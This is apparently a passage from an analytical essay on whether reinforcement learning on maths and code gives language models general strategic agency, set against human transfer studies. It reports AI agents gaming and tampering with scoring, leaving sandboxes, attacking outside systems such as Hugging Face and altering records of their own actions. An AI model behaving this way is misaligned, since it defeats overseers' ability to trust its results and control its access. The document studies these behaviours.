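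Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, repeated the exercise at a much larger scale. They trained one of Anthropic's large models on 80 environments from its real training programme that they knew could be cheated. In simulated security tests, the trained model left its permitted area and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring, and it gave dangerous advice about weapons when a grader seemed likely to reward it. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack.

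However, the model appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader or when misbehaving would not earn a high score. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect rewards beyond the task at hand. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, the change appeared in ordinary conversation. Qi and colleagues' model would now take long, harmful sequences of actions in pursuit of a goal, which comes close to strategic agency, but the only goal it pursued this way was a high score.

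The comparison with the starting model doesn't separate the effect of cheating from that of the large amount of extra reinforcement learning. The extra training could have made the model more persistent or better at attacking computers even if it had never cheated. Training a copy of the starting model for as long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would show how much the cheating contributed.

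Such a disposition is also easy to miss. Qi and colleagues warn that ordinary tests of behaviour would hardly have revealed their model's problem. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic also acknowledged that its pre-release audits of its released models had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

"Training on code" is therefore too broad a label. Rewarding a model for passing tests is the same as rewarding it for writing correct code only if the tests catch every shortcut. If they don't, the training also rewards shortcuts, and the evidence suggests that rewarding shortcuts and rewarding correct code have very different effects on what a model does elsewhere.

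### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

One case arose outside experiments on this subject, in July 2026, when OpenAI was using tens of thousands of separate agents to test how well its models could exploit known software flaws. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with a researcher from Redwood Research.

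Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Within hours they had another way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get around that check. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI had never switched the check on, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

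The agents showed several parts of strategic agency at once. They divided up the work, assigned tasks and worked at the problem for days. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway. Many took an interest in altering the records of their own actions, but this deception was aimed at the scoring program. In a summary, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

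A competing explanation is that the agents malfunctioned because they had impossible tasks and almost unlimited time. OpenAI's technical report comes closest to this view, which it qualifies by calling the behaviour misaligned but attributing it to an "outlier scenario". Two findings give this explanation some support. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software that surround its public products.

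The impossible tasks explain when the agents began to misbehave much better than they explain why the agents then recruited helpers, which a program that had merely broken down would not do. OpenAI's review of its training records suggests that the agents were doing something they had learned. During training, models had earned rewards for getting answers in unintended ways and for probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and both behaviours became more common as training went on. Agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages in training since May. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate practice with a teamwork tool, which would mean that a useful habit had transferred to a setting where it was unwanted.

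Persistence seems to have transferred in the same way. The models rarely gave up on a task, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to join the others. Such persistence is valuable when an agent is repairing software, but dangerous when its task has no permitted solution.

The incident is limited evidence of *general* strategic agency, though. The agents had trained on automatically scored computer tasks, and they misbehaved on a computer task that they expected a program to score. In research on people, this would count as near transfer. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so that part rests on OpenAI's account. The investigators also had no access to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

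Some of the agents may also have been following the others, and might not have attacked Hugging Face on their own. METR found that, of the 533 agents in contact for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, partly from a general inclination to help their peers. OpenAI also lists the messages between agents among the causes of the incident. However, METR's report quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

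## Are people a good guide to language models?

Psychologists have studied transfer for far longer than AI researchers have, so their results are an obvious basis for a forecast. A forecast about language models based on studies of people would have been right on several points and badly wrong on one.

| Pattern | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Fairer comparisons shrink the gain | Programming lessons: 0.64 standard deviations against untreated groups, 0.15 against treated ones | Mathematics training: 24 points on a programming test against the base model, under 1 point against a copy that practised conversation |
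| Dispositions can change without skills | Chess pupils in Bangladesh took more risks | Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions |
| Practice can damage other skills | Rarely: first-graders in Mainz missed 25 lessons for memory training and did no worse on any test | Often: training a small model in one environment lowered all 12 scores in the others |

Further training can directly damage a model's existing abilities, whereas a child who gives up an hour of music for chess usually loses only what the music hour would have taught. The chess trials suggest that mathematics training would leave a model's negotiating ability roughly unchanged, but experiments on models suggest that it could noticeably improve or worsen that ability.

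In *The New Associationism*, the philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2026) treats AI as a provisional model of human learning. His reasons are that people and AI systems both learn to use language, play chess and recognise new objects, and that nobody has a well-developed theory of how people do it. He concedes that AI systems learn from vastly more data than people do, use learning procedures with no known counterpart in the brain, and fail in ways that people don't.

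Rothschild reasons from machines to people, and it is harder to justify reasoning from people to machines. Researchers can train a model and look at the result, so a sound experiment on models should outweigh an analogy with schoolchildren. Rothschild also argues that one gradual, error-correcting kind of learning works across many domains. But a shared way of learning need not produce a general ability. Thorndike also thought that all learning worked the same way, by strengthening connections, and he expected little transfer.

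### The student with 10,000 hours

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks models generalise "dramatically worse than people". In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he explained this with two imaginary students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said that models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

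The comparison shows that a contest score is a poor guide to other work when someone has trained heavily for the contest. It doesn't show that the 10,000 hours failed to transfer, because the second student is more talented, having done about as well with a hundredth of the practice. Suppose a contest score is talent plus the effect of practice, and both students score 100. The first might have 50 from talent and 50 from practice, and the second 90 and 10. If a tenth of the practice effect carries over to a job, the first student brings 55 to it and the second brings 91. The second has the better career even though practice helped the first more.

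Sutskever suspects that this happens to models. He thinks the company teams that build new reinforcement-learning tasks often take their ideas from the tests they want a new model to do well on. His other suggestion, which he calls more whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded.

He also argues that people are better learners than models. Evolution might explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, since our ancestors needed good eyesight. It can't have prepared anyone for algebra or programming, so he thinks people's ability to learn these subjects is evidence of a better general method of learning. Even if he is right, we can't conclude that models will get less far transfer than people, who get almost none from chess or memory training, because models start with different knowledge and train in different ways.

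Sutskever's example of a man who lost his emotions through brain damage bears more directly on agency. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever compares emotions to a *value function*, a running estimate of how well things are going before the final result is in. This is a single case that Sutskever had read about and described from memory. If it is accurate, a person can lose much of the ability to decide what to do and still be able to solve puzzles.

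### Will broader training generalise?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is much more optimistic about reinforcement learning, though he also starts from the observation that narrow training generalises poorly. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that text prediction once had the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-1 learned from a fairly small collection of fiction, and models that improved on such a collection didn't improve much elsewhere. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web, and general abilities began to appear. For example, GPT-2 could continue a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

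Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gives no figures, and his company sells the models.

Amodei and Sutskever disagree less about mathematics and code than their conclusions suggest, because neither expects contest problems alone to produce a general strategist. They differ on whether adding hundreds of other tasks would produce one or only make the model better at those tasks. The experiments that mixed environments somewhat support Amodei's view, though they were small.

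The analogy with GPT-2 is weak because training tasks are harder to produce in reinforcement learning. With text, the model's prediction can be checked against the next word, so OpenAI could broaden the training data by doing little more than collecting more pages. In reinforcement learning, somebody has to build each task and find a way to score it. Amodei admits to a little uncertainty about work that is hard to verify, such as writing a novel, making a fundamental scientific discovery or planning a mission to Mars. The Mars mission is a clear case of long-range planning.

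Participants in an online forum have tried to estimate how much improvement on checkable tasks helps with other tasks. A sceptic guessed that less than 10% of the improvement carries over. Another participant guessed that a model would need three to ten times as many olympiad problems as directly relevant ones to get equally good at, for example, judging which of two proofs is clearer.

These guesses sound alike but are far apart. Amodei says that scores tend to rise with the logarithm of training, so suppose that each tenfold increase in practice adds a fixed number of points:

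gain = points per tenfold increase × log₁₀(number of relevant problems)

With 10,000 relevant problems, the gain is four steps. If an olympiad problem is worth a tenth of a relevant one, 10,000 olympiad problems are worth 1,000 relevant ones, and the gain is three steps. The spillover is then 75%, even at the pessimistic end of the second guess. But both assumptions are guesses, and the sceptic pointed out that outsiders don't know which tasks the companies train on. The nearest measurement is Huan and colleagues' index for other kinds of reasoning, which is about 15 without the unreliable planning score. That is closer to the sceptic's figure, but it comes from tests that do have answer keys.

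### What a model already knows

Children know little about strategy when they start chess lessons, but a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, including military history, business advice and accounts of negotiations, before anyone rewards it for a proof. Mathematics training may only prompt the model to use what it already knows. Most people who had read the fortress story failed to apply it to the tumour puzzle until they got a hint, and the training could work like that hint.

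If so, a model could show far transfer without having learned any strategy from mathematics, and the human experiments would underestimate that transfer because their participants had less prior knowledge to draw on. A prompt should also produce much of the same effect. Li and Shirado came close to testing this when they had GPT-4o reason through 15 steps before choosing, which made it much less cooperative without further training.

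The philosopher Toby Ord's calculation in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) fits this account, although he uses it to make a different point. He estimates that text prediction gives a model about 3 bits of information per token for most of its training. An attempt that simply passes or fails provides, at most:

information in bits = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

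Here p is the model's chance of success. An attempt yields at most 1 bit of information, when p = 0.5, and only 0.29 bits when p = 0.05. Ord estimates that a long mathematical attempt takes more than 10,000 tokens and that an agent's attempt at a task of an hour or more may take a million. By his figures, text prediction can supply at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on mathematics, and about 3 million times as much as reinforcement learning on the longest tasks.

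In Huan and colleagues' experiment, one pass through 47,000 problems with 16 attempts at each makes 752,000 attempts. Each attempt provides at most one bit, which records whether the answer to a mathematics problem was right. The total is therefore at most 94 kilobytes, about the size of a plain text file of 16,000 words. These bits contain no instruction in a field such as negotiation, although a short guide to it would fit in a file that size. Choosing one habit out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The training therefore provides far too little information to teach a new field, but more than enough to change which of its existing strategies a model tends to use.

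Ord concludes that reinforcement produces depth without breadth, so developers should find fewer abilities they hadn't aimed for. He points out that Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems usually got worse at learning one Atari game after training on another, and that its superhuman Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe. But those systems started with no general knowledge for the training to draw on. Ord also notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit can provide more than one bit, and that much web text isn't worth learning.

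His argument is much weaker for dispositions, because a model needs a lot of information to learn contract law but very little to become more inclined to keep trying or to look for a way around a rule.

### Sixty years of practice

The coding and chess courses for children lasted between 8 and 30 hours. A person spending ten minutes on each of those 752,000 attempts would need about 125,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work. A null result after 30 hours of chess is therefore weak evidence about the effects of training on that scale.

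Grandmasters and professional footballers are the closest human equivalents, and their results in unfamiliar games were not encouraging. If anything, selection should have made them look more strategic, since they chose their profession and were good enough to stay in it. Longer training doesn't guarantee broader benefits for models either. Surge AI's model trained on office tasks got worse on later passes through the same tasks.

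A model uses one set of parameters for everything, but that isn't enough to make its skills general. A person also has only one brain, and the market sellers in Kolkata still couldn't do their sums on a school test.

People and language models differ in what happens between lessons. A chess pupil goes home, talks with family, does homework and sleeps, all of which keeps other skills in use. A model being trained on mathematics gets only mathematics until the run ends, unless its developers mix in something else. Each update makes certain mathematical answers more probable by adjusting parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, such as writing letters. This is probably why models show side effects, good and bad, that researchers hardly ever see in children. Models can still tie what they learn to a particular setting. For example, a model that Anthropic deliberately mistrained misbehaved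 mainly where it could see a score to win.

### Hard problems and persistence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares focus more on what training inclines a model to do. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that hard problems favour systems that persist, plan and adapt. An AI that gives up at the first obstacle won't cure cancer, so companies that want a cure will end up selecting for AIs that don't give up.

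Suppose that in half of its attempts a model tries another route if the first fails, and in the other half it gives up. On a hard problem, persistent attempts succeed 40% of the time and the rest 10%. Persistent attempts then make up 80% of those that earn a reward (0.20 out of 0.25), and training makes persistence more common. On an easy problem, where both kinds succeed 95% of the time, persistent attempts are still half of those rewarded, so training does not favour them. The argument therefore applies specifically to hard problems, and companies keep making their training problems harder.

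In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" an outcome if it reliably steers towards it, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it has feelings. Soares had argued earlier, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, that this outcome needn't be the one the training rewarded. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting good meals and friends who admire them. Similarly, a model rewarded for correct proofs might come to pursue high scores, or something else that went along with correct proofs in training.

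Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is OpenAI's model o1. In a 2024 security exercise, the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, and o1 found a way to launch a new copy that output the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that o1 had trained on generic puzzles rather than hacking, and that the "driven" behaviour came automatically. If so, this is a good example of transfer. But OpenAI has never published o1's full training mix, and a model trained on a lot of programming will have had practice at getting broken software to run. o1 had also been told to find a way in.

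The argument is strongest for persistence within an assigned task, which fits how OpenAI's agents behaved in July 2026. Taking up long-term aims of its own would be a further step for a model, and no training experiment described so far has shown mathematics or correctly graded code causing it. Evidence from people can't settle the question. Mathematicians work on a proof for years without obviously becoming more ruthless, but they also have appetites and friendships that did not come from mathematics.

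*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a forum post written shortly after OpenAI announced o3, attributes the risk of strategic agency more to the training method than to the difficulty of the problems. It argues that a system that only predicts text has no reason to plan ahead, whereas reinforcement learning rewards planning directly. This contrast is too sharp, because predicting what a general or a chess player will write next takes some grasp of their plans. Text prediction can therefore teach a model to plan without giving it a use for planning, and reinforcement learning then gives it one.

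### A system that knows only science

The opposite hope is that a system confined to science would stay narrow. Hubinger (2020) describes an approach called "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model only on scientific and mathematical problems inside a sandbox, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't modelling anything outside the sandbox. A system that had never modelled people would be much less able to trick them. Hubinger also suggests that modelling agents such as humans may make a system more inclined to act like an agent.

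He had doubts about it even then. He thought that the best possible STEM systems would probably have goals that put them at odds with people, and that a model that stayed in its sandbox might still build one that didn't. Such a system also couldn't help researchers make other AIs safe, because that requires thinking about humans.

Today's models don't meet the proposal's main condition. A company may reward a language model only for proofs in the last stage of training, but the model has already learned about people from the human writing used in the first stage. A system that learned mathematics without any human text would have no human strategies to draw on. The evidence on language models would hardly apply to it, and DeepMind's game-playing systems would be a better guide.

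### Better controls for children than for machines

Some of the disagreement between the evidence on people and the evidence on models may come from how researchers ran the experiments. The English chess trial covered 100 schools, and brain-training researchers argued for years over what a control group should do. Many studies of models compare a trained model only with its base model, much as the early chess studies compared pupils with classmates who had no extra lessons.

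Good controls are much easier to set up with models than with people. Two copies of a model start out identical, and taking a test doesn't tire either copy or improve its score the next time. Researchers still need to repeat the training, because results from a single run can be very misleading.

For these reasons, a large gain in a model study shouldn't count as evidence that models transfer better than people until someone has repeated the study with an active control, and the same caution applies to the losses.

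### Record mathematics scores and ordinary office work

The most capable models might seem to offer a more direct answer. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on a mathematics scale kept by the research group Epoch AI.

Epoch AI has also given models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%. A later test of six models included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of ability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

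These results don't establish that mathematical ability fails to transfer. A system needs to find a proof only once, and a computer can check whether it is correct. A system that finds a certain proof in one attempt out of a thousand has a better than 99% chance of finding it in 5,000 attempts. The same success rate would be useless in an office, where someone might have to read 5,000 drafts to find a good one. Success in mathematics can therefore make a model that is right only occasionally look more capable than it is. A score of 65% is also respectable for work that Epoch AI pays people to do.

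Hong and colleagues give two further reasons for the gap. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the benchmark, like a student drilled for the SAT. Even mathematics and programming don't improve together. Lee puts Astra at 164 on Epoch AI's software scale, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

Strategy games seem to point the other way. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with *Slay the Spire*, a game about building a deck of cards and planning battles, to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Better reasoning learned from mathematics could explain this improvement, but so could practice at games.

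Outsiders can't tell which, because the companies don't publish their training data, which plainly includes more than mathematics and code. OpenAI says it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional environments, and presents the model as able to fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Someone who saw only Astra's mathematics record and its office scores might conclude that training on mathematics had produced the office skills.

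Both theories predict the same results from a company like this. If training on mathematics makes a model better at office work, the model's office scores will rise. If it doesn't, the company will notice the weakness and train the model on office work, and the scores will rise anyway. To test which theory is right, someone would have to train a second copy without the office tasks, and at this scale only the developer can do that.
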